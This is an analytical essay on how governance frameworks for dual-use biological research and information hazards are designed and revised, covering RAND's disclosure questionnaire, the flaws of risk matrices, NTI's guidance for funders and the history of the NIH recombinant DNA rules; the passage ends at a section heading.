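# Revising governance frameworks for dual-use research and hazardous information

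## What these frameworks do and why they go out of date

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but someone could also use its results to cause harm. Much of biology fits that description loosely. Governments worry most about a narrower category called dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is life sciences research that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a serious threat. Universities, funders, journals, companies and governments deal with such work through frameworks, which are written rules that set out what needs review, who reviews it, what questions reviewers must answer, and what happens as a result. Similar frameworks exist for flaws in software and for dangerous capabilities in AI models. Frameworks go out of date because they are written with particular techniques and threats in mind, and these change.

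These frameworks have to settle questions like one a journal faced in 2013. Researchers had found what looked like an eighth type of botulinum toxin, the nerve poison that causes botulism. Two papers reported that its gene differed substantially from those of the seven known types, A to G, and that the antitoxins for those types did not neutralise it. The researchers asked to publish without depositing the gene sequence in a public database, since a malicious reader might use it to obtain the toxin. The journal agreed because nobody had yet developed an antitoxin. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), this probably hindered work on a countermeasure, since few groups could pursue one without the sequence or the toxin. When other laboratories did receive strains of the bacterium, they found the toxin less novel than reported, and an existing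 antitoxin neutralised it. The journal's reason for withholding the sequence was therefore mistaken, and withholding it may well have delayed the discovery of that mistake.

The researchers were trying to avoid an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". A toxin's gene sequence is a data hazard because it is specific detail that someone can put to use. An idea hazard needs no detail. For example, a capable weapons developer may gain a good deal just from knowing that a fission bomb is possible. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility that is already public. Adversaries have many possible ways of doing harm to search through, and pointing to one shortens the search.

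The botulinum decision also involved most of the parts of a framework. Scope is which people and which work the rules cover. US dual-use policies, for example, have covered only federally funded research. The trigger is the condition that brings a project or a piece of information under review. A list-based trigger depends on whether an item is on a published list. Botulinum toxin is on the US list of select agents, which are pathogens and toxins whose possession and use US law regulates. A risk-based trigger depends on a judgement of what the work could lead to, whatever the item. Assessment is the review itself, which a committee called an institutional review entity (IRE) carries out in a US research institution. The decision that follows may be to go ahead, change the plan, publish in full or publish in part. Appeal lets the researcher, or someone who needs the withheld data, contest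 that decision, and revision changes the rules themselves.

### Simple, transparent, repeatable

A framework is simple if a researcher or safety officer can quickly tell whether it covers a case and what to do next. It is transparent if outsiders can see the rules, the reasons for a decision and who made it. It is repeatable if other assessors, or the same ones later, reach the same result on the same case. A framework can hardly have all three qualities at once and still catch the hazards that matter.

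A short list of pathogens is simple, public and easy to apply consistently, but it misses any danger that isn't on it. Evans, Beal and colleagues (2020) write in *Embrace experimentation in biosecurity governance* that relying on a list presupposes that "we already know what to worry about". The International Genetically Engineered Machine (iGEM) competition, which each year draws around 6,000 students and members of community laboratories from more than 40 countries, used to compare teams' genetic sequences with those of known pathogens. The check flagged harmless work and missed projects whose risks had nothing to do with known pathogens, so iGEM moved to screening for what a sequence does. Two members of iGEM's safety committee co-wrote the article, which gives no error rates from before and after the change, so the case is good evidence that the old check failed but weaker evidence that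 the new one works.

Frameworks that rely on broad judgement cover more research, but assessors then disagree about what falls within them. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes a two-day workshop in October 2024 at which 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed a new US policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. One participant asked how anyone was supposed to define "directly" in the phrase "could be directly misapplied". Another noted that a category covering changes to a pathogen's host range would, read literally, include routine work with *E. coli* across a whole campus. Several expected institutions to interpret the same rules differently. The term "gain-of-function research" causes similar problems because it means any research that gives a biological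 agent a new or stronger property. It therefore covers everyday gene editing as well as experiments that make a virus spread more easily, and only some of this work is dangerous.

Workshop participants predicted the disagreement, but the researchers did not measure it, since nobody scored the same set of cases independently. Still, the participants would have had to apply the policy if the government had not withdrawn it in 2025. They saw no easy solution either. One said that institutions need a list for guidance, but that with a list, things outside it "are now automatically okay".

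Transparency carries a risk, because a public account of what a framework fails to catch helps anyone who wants to get past it. Bostrom observed that the better defenders focus on their greatest weaknesses, the more an adversary can learn from their conclusions. In at least one case, according to Lewis and colleagues, American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme. But secrecy can also draw attention to what it is meant to hide. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Evans and colleagues offer a partial solution. They argue that discussing specific gaps in public can be hazardous, but discussing how governance works is less so. On that view, an institution could publish its questions, procedures and record of revisions while withholding some individual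 judgements.

### Rules for materials, applied to information

Locks, inventories and licences go a long way towards controlling a vial of virus, but anyone can copy information and nobody can recall it. Lewis and colleagues argue that biosecurity is still organised around materials, and that this suits information badly for other reasons too. No "bright lines" separate biological facts that are safe to publish from those that are not. Most findings build on earlier public ones, so papers that each looked harmless may together provide a dangerous capability. When Lewis and colleagues wrote, US dual-use policy applied to seven types of experiment on a subset of select agents, and they found it easy to imagine hazardous work that the policy did not cover.

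The hazard also depends on who might use the information, which a list of organisms cannot capture. Easily discovered facts can circulate if the only likely adversaries are few and highly skilled, since they probably know those facts already or soon will. But if there are many unskilled adversaries, most of them may be unable to discover even these facts on their own.

They make three proposals. One is to predict which work will produce hazardous information before anyone does it, because a public dispute over whether to suppress a finished paper draws attention to it. Factors to consider include how much the result would add to the existing capacity for harm, whether it would supply the hardest missing part of a larger problem, and whether it could make up for money, equipment or skill that an attacker lacks.

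Another is to spell out how, and how much, the information would help both good and bad actors. They compare the toxin with an Australian experiment from 2001, in which researchers added an immune-system gene to mousepox and found that the modified virus killed vaccinated mice. They judge that the botulinum sequence meant, at worst, a new weapon of terror, so the balance may favour at least limited disclosure. Because mousepox is related to smallpox, the worst case for the Australian experiment was a smallpox virus that resists vaccination, which would threaten civilisation. The arguments for disclosure may have to be stronger in that case.

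Their last proposal is to disclose information in the way that most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. That could mean verifying who gets access to a dataset, or not drawing attention to a misuse that a reader could infer.

This advice is sensible, but it relies on judgement, so two committees could follow it conscientiously and still disagree. Practitioners later made the same complaint about the US policy. Lewis and colleagues also say that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, but in the botulinum case caution slowed the discovery that the hazard was smaller than feared. They partly address this by adding that information clarifying a hazard is very valuable.

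### How a framework ages

New techniques can make a framework's definitions out of date. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), the report of a London conference held by the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), gives an example. At the time, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counted an organism as genetically engineered if it carried DNA from a different genus. But biologists had learned to change organisms substantially by deleting, duplicating or rearranging sequences within a single genus. The definition did not cover those changes, so although it was still clear, it no longer had much to do with risk.

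Knowledge about who might misuse research also changes. Evans and colleagues note that export controls treat threats as likely to come from abroad. If the evidence begins to point to insiders in domestic laboratories, a framework built on export controls is out of date even though the science has not changed.

Frameworks can also go out of date as the cost and skill needed to use published information fall. Building an organism from scratch requires its genome, as Lewis and colleagues note, and many genomes are public. A genome published when synthesis was far too expensive and difficult for most people to attempt becomes more hazardous as synthesis gets cheaper, but no new finding triggers a review.

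Rules can also become stricter than the evidence supports. When casting metal parts was poorly understood, regulators required extra metal as a safety margin. Engineers now understand casting well, but the requirement was still in force when Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University described it at the IRGC conference.

Scholars of regulation use the term "pacing problem" for the mismatch between the speed of technology and the speed of law, which leaves some activities under obsolete rules and others under none. Faster rule-making would ease this problem but not a deeper one, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in 1980. While a technology is new enough to control, people know too little about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. By the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus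 and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018), because companies have invested in the technology and people have arranged their lives around it. Collingridge's remedies included keeping options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct, and a revision clause applies this advice to the rules themselves.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the dilemma is real but not disabling, and that scientific research is one of the better cases. Knowledge of the risks is very weak there, but control is strong because public agencies can attach conditions to funding or declare a moratorium, and researchers form small, closely connected networks. Agencies and scientists used such means for recombinant DNA in the 1970s and again for gain-of-function work on influenza. The article concedes that the lack of a catastrophe so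 far may only be luck. The argument is also weaker for research results than for experiments, because a funder can halt a project but has almost no leverage over findings once they are public. For information, the stage at which control is difficult and slow can therefore begin on the day of publication.

### Revising on a schedule, after an event, or from scratch

A scheduled review must take place by a fixed date or at a fixed interval. A sunset clause is a stricter version, under which a rule lapses unless somebody renews it. Event-driven revision follows an incident, a discovery or a political decision; the US DURC policies, for example, followed a dispute over experiments with H5N1 influenza. Replacement means withdrawing the old text and writing a new one. These types can overlap, since a political decision can lead to a replacement. Some authors also describe theirs as a living framework,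 which they intend to update continually from experience, but updates are easy to postpone when no date is set.

Frameworks are usually revised in response to events. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, use the phrase "reality bites back" for cases where a rule fails visibly or its opponents undermine it, and events force a change. The public accepts reform more readily after a crisis, but speakers at the IRGC conference recalled mixed results. Some crises led to lasting systems for learning, while others led to piecemeal changes, late ones or no helpful ones.

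McCray and colleagues studied how often governments use a more deliberate approach they call planned adaptation, which means committing from the start to re-evaluate a rule and systematically gathering new evidence for that purpose. They collected 32 US federal initiatives that seemed to involve reviewing existing rules, mostly in environment, health and safety. Only five met both requirements. Six others were official promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that agencies had carried out any of them. Some agencies changed rules without gathering evidence. The highway safety agency produced a series of studies of its past rules, but its own staff could not connect them to any later adjustment. The survey was informal and covered only one country, so five in 32 should not be taken as a general rate. The six unconfirmed promises are perhaps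 its most useful finding for anyone planning to write "we will review this policy regularly".

The EPA's programme for air quality standards was the best of the five. Congress required a fresh scientific review of each standard every five years, and for particulate matter it also paid for research to inform the coming reviews. The agency often ran late, but it still changed the particle standard three times after 1980. The focus moved from visible smoke to particles under 10 micrometres, and then to those under 2.5, as studies linked the smaller ones more strongly to illness. Some standards for other pollutants became looser. McCray and colleagues think regular reviews also encourage research, because researchers and funders have little reason to study a question that officials regard as closed.

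The model may not fully carry over to dual-use research. Regulators can measure air pollution regularly, but deliberate misuse of research is rare and often secret, so a biosecurity framework could pass every scheduled review without anyone learning whether it prevents harm.

Evans and colleagues try to deal with this by treating governance as an experiment. Policy designers would state their assumptions as hypotheses, choose measures before the policy starts, share failures and near misses, and then adjust the policy. Their example of a missed chance is an FBI unit that set out to work with biologists as partners instead of policing them. The FBI collected baseline data on what scientists thought of law enforcement, but no measures that would have shown later whether the partnership improved security. iGEM did better in 2016, when a student team claimed to be building a gene drive, a genetic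 change designed to spread through a wild population. iGEM worked out with the team what it had actually done, wrote one of the first policies on gene drives and passed on the lessons. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with experiments has limits. Nobody can test a security rule by letting it fail catastrophically. Near misses are only a substitute for the outcome that matters, but they are probably the best one available, and in 2020 the field had no systematic way of learning from them.

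The main objection to all planned revision is that unstable rules are expensive to follow and easy to weaken. McCray and colleagues take it seriously, asking whether it is fair to make someone comply with a rule that the regulator may soon soften or remove. Agencies told them that writing new rules already stretched their budgets. Institutions also bear costs, and participants in the workshop on the 2024 US policy complained of new administrative work without new money. At the IRGC conference, Kenneth Oye of MIT described a standoff in which firms fear that revision will only tighten the rules, while regulators fear that it will invite demands for deregulation. Either fear can be justified. In 2012, the US government set fuel economy targets that ran to 2025, with a review partway through. Oil prices then fell well below what officials had expected, which weakened the economic case for the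 targets as the review approached.

A published timetable partly addresses this, since people can plan for a change they know is coming. Separating roles also helps. In all five of McCray's cases, the body that assessed the evidence was somewhat separate from the one that decided whether to change the rule, which makes it harder to present a political retreat as a scientific finding. McCray and colleagues would also reserve planned adaptation for areas where the facts are very uncertain or the stakes are high. None of this guarantees that a review will happen. The five-year air quality reviews were required by law, yet several began only after outside groups sued and a court ordered the agency to proceed.

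## RAND's questionnaire for deciding what research to publish

No court is likely to do that for rules that an institution writes for itself, so the institution has to keep them current. RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs the Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, and some of the centre's findings could help someone cause harm. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) set out how the centre should decide which findings to publish. They wanted a process that was simple, transparent, actionable, improvable and repeatable, and they hoped other institutions would build on it.

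A judgement about information triggers the framework, whatever organism the project concerns. RAND needed this because its researchers also study subjects like AI in biology and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules), where a report could be hazardous without involving a select agent. The framework covers only information. Atanda and colleagues warn that a laboratory would probably find it insufficient and should treat it as a starting point to adapt.

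Atanda and colleagues argue that publication can matter a great deal, using Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme as their main example. By their account, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then the group's deputy leader, started the programme after studying Western biomedical publications, and followed methods from peer-reviewed journals. The group built a rudimentary laboratory and began growing the bacterium, but never carried out an attack. Lewis and colleagues pointed to American concern about bioterrorism, but Atanda and colleagues stress the published methods, which helps explain why one of their main remedies is to leave methods out of publications.

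To write the questions, they searched two databases and collected 438 peer-reviewed publications and 104 other documents, then kept the relevant ones and consulted senior RAND experts. They used two planning aids to check that the questions were broad enough. One was the list of who, what, where, when, why and how. The other was a strategic planning model that separates ends, ways and means, with a hazardous piece of information as the "end". They then tested the questions on invented scenarios in a tabletop exercise and on real RAND projects in dry runs. They don't report how many projects they tried, how many people assessed each one or what changed as a result. The trials are therefore some evidence that researchers can complete the form, but hardly any that it sorts projects correctly.

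### From proposal to publication

The project's lead researcher, or principal investigator, begins the process while writing the proposal. Part I of the form has ten questions and typically takes less than half an hour. The investigator first considers whether the project is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known type or amplify an existing hazard. If the answer is "yes" or "maybe", the investigator describes the information, who could exploit it, and the nature and severity of the harm it might cause. Part I also covers ways to reduce the risk, plans for sharing the results, and the project's benefits. These include any help in countering the same threat, and unrelated benefits that would be lost if the project stopped or its results stayed secret.

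The organisation's leadership reads these answers alongside the draft proposal. It can approve the project, ask for changes, or stop it even if it would otherwise be approved and funded. If a hazard looks novel, severe or hard to judge, the leadership can convene a board of internal and outside experts. RAND calls this board an independent review entity, but the leadership decides when it meets and can reject its advice. Atanda and colleagues recommend feedback channels for researchers but don't describe any way to appeal.

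Once a project is approved, the investigator completes Part II within eight weeks of the start or by the project's midpoint, whichever comes first. Part II comes after the work begins because some hazards become clear only when it is well under way. It has 16 questions and takes about an hour. Investigators describe the hazards in more detail and score four questions about likelihood. They then answer six questions on what the framework calls consequence management, which covers export controls, mitigation, and the current ability to prevent misuse, detect it early and trace who did it. Atanda and colleagues recognise that these six questions may be beyond an investigator's expertise, so they accept very short answers, or even "I don't know", and expect the leadership to look at these answers more closely.

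At the end of the project, before publication, the team completes both parts again, and the leadership compares the two sets of answers to look for unexpected hazards. This is a sensible time to check because the institution loses control of the information once it publishes. However, Atanda and colleagues expect the repeat to be much quicker because teams can copy over their earlier answers. If a team does this, its first and last assessments will match whether or not anything has changed.

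According to one passage of the paper, answering "no" to the opening question ends the process early, while other passages require Part II for every approved project. In practice, an investigator with a harmless project would probably tick "no" at the top of each form and the leadership would sign it off. This spares most projects a lot of paperwork, but it also lets the person who wants the project approved decide how much detail the leadership receives. The leadership still reads the proposal and can disagree, though the hazards most likely to be missed are those the investigator doesn't recognise.

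### From answers to a decision

The team turns Part II into a recommendation in five steps. It scores likelihood from 1 to 5 and consequences from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). It then averages each set of scores, converts the averages into "anchored" scores, and finds the resulting pair on a five-by-five risk matrix. Each cell corresponds to a risk group, which has a recommended action. RAND provides a spreadsheet that fills in the matrix automatically.

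The likelihood scale comes from the US intelligence agencies. In ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive also known as ICD 203, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) gave analysts seven standard phrases for probability, each with a percentage range. Atanda and colleagues merged the bottom two ranges and the top two, which leaves five:

| RAND score | ICD 203 phrases | Chance |
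|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost no chance, or very unlikely | 1–20% |
| 2 | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| 3 | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| 4 | Likely | 55–80% |
| 5 | Very likely, or almost certain | 80–99% |

The matrix has four risk groups, each with its own recommendation:

| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without hazardous details such as methods or sensitive datasets |
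| High | Proceed, but share the results only with selected people who need to know |
| Critical | Do not conduct the research |

In the paper's example, a hypothetical study has an anchored likelihood score of 3 and an anchored consequence score of 2, meaning a roughly even chance of harm towards the mild end of the scale. These scores put the study in the intermediate group, so the team carries it out and publishes the results but withholds the methodology and any sensitive datasets. Other researchers can't easily check the results without the method. In the botulinum case, withholding one crucial detail probably helped a mistake persist.

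The recommendation for high-risk work may be hard to carry out. An expert on RAND's panel pointed out that it is very difficult to control the spread of information once the government has it, even if it is shared only on a need-to-know basis. The labels could also confuse users. High-risk and critical-risk projects both count as having "major biosecurity information disclosure risks", although the research may go ahead in only one of the two cases. The paper's summary lists withholding methods and data as the treatment for high-risk projects, but the table of actions lists it for the intermediate group.

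A more serious gap is that Atanda and colleagues never define "anchored" in the text. They only tell users to derive the anchored scores with the blank forms, which they supply separately. Since those scores determine the cell, nobody can reproduce a decision from the paper alone. They could easily have explained the step in a sentence, and should have, because the framework is meant to be transparent.

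### What averages and wide bands hide

If an investigator scores the four likelihood questions 5, 1, 1 and 1, the average is 2, the same as for a project that scores 2 on all four. Whether this is reasonable depends on how the questions relate to each other.

If the questions describe separate routes to harm, any of which would be enough, the 5 should dominate. If a score of 5 means a 90% chance, a score of 1 means a 10% chance, and the routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to harm is 1 − (0.1 × 0.9³), or about 93%. But if the questions describe steps that must all happen, the low scores should dominate, and the chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.1³, or 0.09%. An average of 2 corresponds to a chance of 20–45%, which is far too low in the first case and far too high in the second. Anchoring could correct for this, for instance by giving extra weight to the highest answer, but not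 if it only rounds the average to a whole number to fit the matrix.

The consequence score draws on the last four consequence-management questions, which are largely about whether anyone could prevent, detect or attribute misuse. These factors affect how bad an incident would become, but they are a poor guide to how many people a pathogen could kill. Investigators may also answer these questions with "I don't know", and the paper's text gives no rule for averaging that answer.

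The width of the likelihood bands probably matters most. Three of the five scores are for chances above 45%, but hardly any single report has a 45% chance of leading to a biological attack. Almost every realistic estimate for catastrophic misuse would get a 1. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that chances of 0.01% and 1% fall into the same band even though the expected harm differs by orders of magnitude. If an attack would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 100 at 0.01% and 10,000 at 1%. At 19%, which also scores 1, it is 190,000.

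They worry that the matrix may be too strict with unlikely but severe threats of little concern, because these can end up in the intermediate group. Being too lenient seems worse to me as a matter of arithmetic, since a 19% chance of catastrophe would fall in the same corner of the matrix and could get the same advice to publish without the methods.

These are examples of a general problem. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analyzed such grids mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Such a grid can give very different risks the same rating, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher.

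RAND's bands can lead an institution to restrict a smaller risk more tightly than a larger one. One project might have a 21% chance of causing harm at the bottom of a consequence band, while another has a 19% chance of causing harm ten times as bad, at the top of the same band. The expected harm from the 19% project is about nine times greater, but its likelihood score is 1 and the other project's is 2. If the boundary between two risk groups falls between their cells, the 21% project will face tighter restrictions. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) includes a real example from Cox, in which a matrix from a US military standard ranks two environmental hazards in the wrong order.

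Cox found that matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, because decisions based on them can be worse than random. Risks from biological research plausibly follow this pattern. He also found that users have to interpret the categories themselves, so two people may give opposite ratings to the same risk. Little research, he found, had checked whether matrices improve decisions.

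Atanda and colleagues cite Cox and reply that users should treat the matrix as "just one view of a study's risk". For unlikely but severe hazards, they recommend especially careful judgement, which may include calculating the expected harm directly and comparing it with other unlikely but grave events. An institution that followed this advice would avoid the worst errors. But they also call the risk group the "primary" consideration, and a busy leadership team may not consider much else. Also, if leaders must set the matrix aside for the most dangerous projects, it makes decisions more repeatable mainly in the cases where repeatability matters least.

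### Whether two assessors would agree

Nobody appears to have published a test in which several people independently complete RAND's form for the same project. Such a test is feasible, since researchers have done similar ones for software vulnerability scores. RAND could have included one in its dry runs by giving each project to two teams.

The closest evidence comes from AI models. For *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 read the titles and abstracts of 1,000 biology preprints and score each from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, most of them based on government lists of worrying research. The model scored every preprint three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The researchers measured agreement among the three scores with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A common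 rule of thumb requires at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. None of the 17 criteria reached 0.80, and fewer than half reached 0.67. Agreement was fairly good on whether the work involved a pathogen of concern (0.78) and poor on whether the abstract described synthesis routes (0.33). Sharma and colleagues partly attributed the low figures to loose definitions in criteria they had devised themselves.

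Scores varied between models as well as within one. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave preprints selected by the same keyword filter an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1, about a sixfold difference. These are older models reading abstracts, with no large-scale check against human judgement, and their results may not carry over to RAND's investigators. Still, a written rubric for each criterion and a numerical scale weren't enough to make the models' scores consistent. RAND would need its own evidence before calling its process repeatable.

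### What "living" commits RAND to

Atanda and colleagues say that "periodic updates" of the forms, guidance and scoring should draw on lessons from past assessments, new science and policy, and emerging threats. They encourage institutions to audit their oversight regularly, suggest keeping a log of projects, decisions and reasons, and ask them to consider publishing anonymised case summaries. These steps would help, but the paper sets no date or interval for updates and contains no record of versions. It recommends appointing an official or committee to monitor compliance by making sure that people submit and review the forms on time, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for revising the framework.

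The framework singles out "information hazards of concern", which Atanda and colleagues define in the same terms as DURC. They took the wording from the 2024 US policy on dual-use research, which their footnote lists among the "previous" policies. The government issued a replacement nine months after the paper came out. The wording may still be usable, but someone should check, and it isn't clear under the framework who should do this or when.

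There seems to be no later public version of the framework, and no public evidence that another institution has adopted it. In 2026 RAND produced a separate tool for scoring the risks of using AI to modify viruses, which RAND lists among Adeline E. Williams's publications. A year without a revision may only mean that the framework didn't need one, but outsiders can't tell whether RAND reviewed it and left it unchanged or forgot about it. McCray and colleagues had the same problem with official promises that they could not confirm. Most frameworks could solve it with a dated note saying "reviewed, no change".

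### Six questions about benefits

RAND's matrix has no axis for benefits. Investigators describe benefits in words, and the leadership weighs that description against a numerical risk score, which gives the score an advantage. Greene and Casagrande (2022), in *A Simple Benefit Assessment Framework to Support Decisions on Human Pathogen Research*, tried to make benefits easier to assess with a flowchart of six yes-or-no questions. The result is one of five levels, from "extremely uncertain benefits" to "more certain benefits".

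The central idea is to set an upper bound on the benefit of research. Experts disagree about whether a given experiment will lead to a vaccine, so Greene and Casagrande assume that it will and that the vaccine will protect everyone from the disease. The benefit then can't exceed the harm that the pathogen would otherwise have done. If the pathogen is unlikely to harm anyone, even completely successful research on it has little public health value.

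Reviewers therefore first ask whether the research aims at a countermeasure for some other disease, which counts in its favour. They then ask whether any variant of the pathogen has circulated, is circulating or will soon circulate in people or domestic animals, and whether the same is true of the specific genotypes under study. Work on a strain that is currently infecting people scores near the top, while work on a modified virus that is unlikely ever to evolve naturally scores near the bottom. If a pathogen is studied as a model for another, reviewers score the disease it represents, so research on a feline virus as a model for HIV counts as HIV research.

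The answers also help assess risk. A laboratory accident could introduce a pathogen that isn't circulating, and publishing a new genotype could give an attacker an idea that few people had. So the projects with the least certain benefits often carry extra risks, and Greene and Casagrande would allow them only if the remaining risk is minimal. They note exceptions, such as countermeasure research that involves publishing a dangerous modification.

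This tool should be more repeatable than RAND's form, because many of the answers are matters of record and reviewers don't have to predict the results of the research. It is harder to judge whether a variant will soon evolve, and non-experts may well disagree. The upper bound also seems unfair to research on deliberate attacks. Smallpox no longer circulates, so work on a surrogate for it scores towards the uncertain end, even though people study smallpox defences because somebody might release the virus. The tool covers only public health benefits, and Greene and Casagrande insist that reviewers must assess scientific merit, safety and security separately.

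They discussed the approach with more than a dozen experts and proposed an international workshop where participants would score imaginary proposals and compare results, which would have been a good first test of repeatability. But the project is unfinished and needs more funding, according to a note on the web page for *A Simple Benefit Assessment Framework to Support Decisions on Human Pathogen Research*.

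### NTI's guidance for funders

Funders see proposals before work begins and can refuse to pay for it. In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, published *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* for funders. The guidance applies only to proposals that have passed scientific review and made the shortlist. This saves a great deal of effort, but a rejected applicant may take a hazardous idea to another funder without anyone having examined its risks.

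The guidance has three steps. The first is a rapid screen, in which the funder checks whether the proposal involves a pathogen with known epidemic or pandemic potential, a modification that could make a biological agent capable of large-scale harm, or an agent whose potential is unknown. This combines a list-based trigger with risk-based ones, so a project can be flagged even if its pathogen isn't on a list. If none of the three applies, ordinary checks are enough.

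Otherwise the funder makes a detailed assessment. Research that could cause widespread harm should go ahead only if the applicant can show that the work will be safe, secure and responsible, and that the team has minimised the remaining risk. The applicant should also have to show that substantial public health benefits are likely in the near term, with a plausible plan to share them fairly around the world, and that no safer research could achieve the same ends. The last condition resembles one that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who contributed to NTI's guidance, proposed in 2014 in the debate that Greene and Casagrande describe. He argued that experiments creating potential pandemic pathogens should proceed only if safer methods can't provide the same public health benefits.

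In the final step, the funder and the researchers agree on protective measures, including plans to review sensitive results before publication and to pause work and notify the funder if something unexpected and dangerous turns up. RAND's investigators reassess their projects at fixed points, whereas this kind of pause can happen at any time. The two approaches would work well together.

NTI uses no scores, so it avoids the problems with averages and matrices. Funders answer a series of questions, and more "yes" answers generally mean more risk. But no number of "yes" answers determines the decision, so two funders could agree on every answer and still decide differently. The near-term benefit condition is also strict enough that a funder who applied it literally would turn down some basic research that might prove valuable decades later.

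NTI's guidance doesn't cover projects done entirely on computers, the kind of work that RAND's form handles best. NTI tells funders to use other guidelines for these projects while it develops its own, and it has promised a separate framework for AI-enabled biological design. The guidance's provisions for revision are also weaker than RAND's. Its appendix still directs funders to the 2024 US policy for a list of dangerous pathogens, and NTI warns that it may update the guidance "without notice", so a funder partway through a grant round could be using an old version without knowing it.

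## The NIH rules for recombinant DNA, 1976 to 2026

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical research, first issued its rules on genetic engineering, the NIH Guidelines, in 1976 and has amended them dozens of times. Unlike NTI, NIH must announce most changes to its rules and invite comments on them. The Guidelines deal with accidents, not deliberate misuse, but few frameworks for risky research have such a long record of revision.

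### From a moratorium to a rulebook

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result inside bacteria. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone the experiments the group found most worrying, such as giving bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics. The group also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee, and that October NIH created what became known as the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC).

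In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow the moratorium. They agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk, and that a few were too dangerous to attempt yet. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, which helps explain why the later rules were about accidents.

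The Guidelines of June 1976 put this agreement into practice with two kinds of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory following standard safe practices, to P4, a sealed facility like those used for the deadliest viruses. Biological containment meant growing the DNA in a host unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The usual host was K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Ordinary K-12 was classed as EK1, a deliberately weakened version as EK2, and a weakened version that had also passed tests in animals as EK3.

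Researchers could offset weaker physical containment (P) with stronger biological containment (EK), or the reverse. To clone random fragments of primate DNA, they needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, because primate cells may carry viruses that infect people. The requirements were lower for DNA from animals less closely related to humans. NIH also banned six kinds of experiment, including work with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, the cloning of potent toxin genes and the release of modified organisms into the environment.

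The system was fairly simple, and two committees that looked up the same experiment would usually find the same level. But the levels were informed guesses. Nobody had measured the risks, so the rules used a species' evolutionary distance from humans as a proxy for danger.

### Loosening the rules

NIH soon began to relax the Guidelines. A revision that took effect in January 1979 lowered many containment levels and exempted some experiments. A year later NIH allowed most work with E. coli K-12 at the lowest level, and it later exempted much of that work. In 1981 two RAC members, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed making the rules voluntary. NIH kept them compulsory for the institutions it funded but relaxed them again in 1982.

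Part of the case for relaxing the NIH rules came from a meeting of infectious disease specialists in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. They concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn E. coli K-12 into an epidemic pathogen, because the strain colonises the human gut poorly and lacks many of the traits that make other strains dangerous. They were less certain that the inserted DNA would never move into hardier bacteria.

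NIH also tested the worry directly. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. The live bacteria did not infect them. Some forms of the recombinant DNA caused infections when the researchers injected them, but far less readily than the virus itself, so putting the viral DNA into bacteria had made it less dangerous.

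By then many laboratories had also used the technique without any known illness. On its own, this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Suppose laboratories do 10,000 experiments and record no accident. A true accident rate above about 3 in 10,000 is then implausible, because it would have had less than a 5% chance of producing that record. But if laboratories notice and report only one accident in ten, rates up to about 3 in 1,000 remain plausible. Either rate might be acceptable if the worst accident could make one technician ill, but not if it could start a pandemic.

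Critics who say that the absence of recorded accidents proves little are right about rare catastrophes. Their objection is weaker against the decisions on E. coli K-12, because NIH also had evidence about why the bacteria were unlikely to cause harm. NIH loosened the rules in steps, starting with the host that scientists understood best, and kept stricter controls on pathogens. That seems a reasonable way to relax a precaution. The K-12 experience gives little support for relaxing controls on a modified influenza virus, which may spread well between people and could cause much more harm in an accident.

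Only one kind of experiment still needs the NIH Director's approval: the deliberate transfer of drug resistance to a microorganism when this could make a disease harder to control (NIH, 2019). The Berg letter had already singled out antibiotic resistance in 1974.

### Who can change the Guidelines

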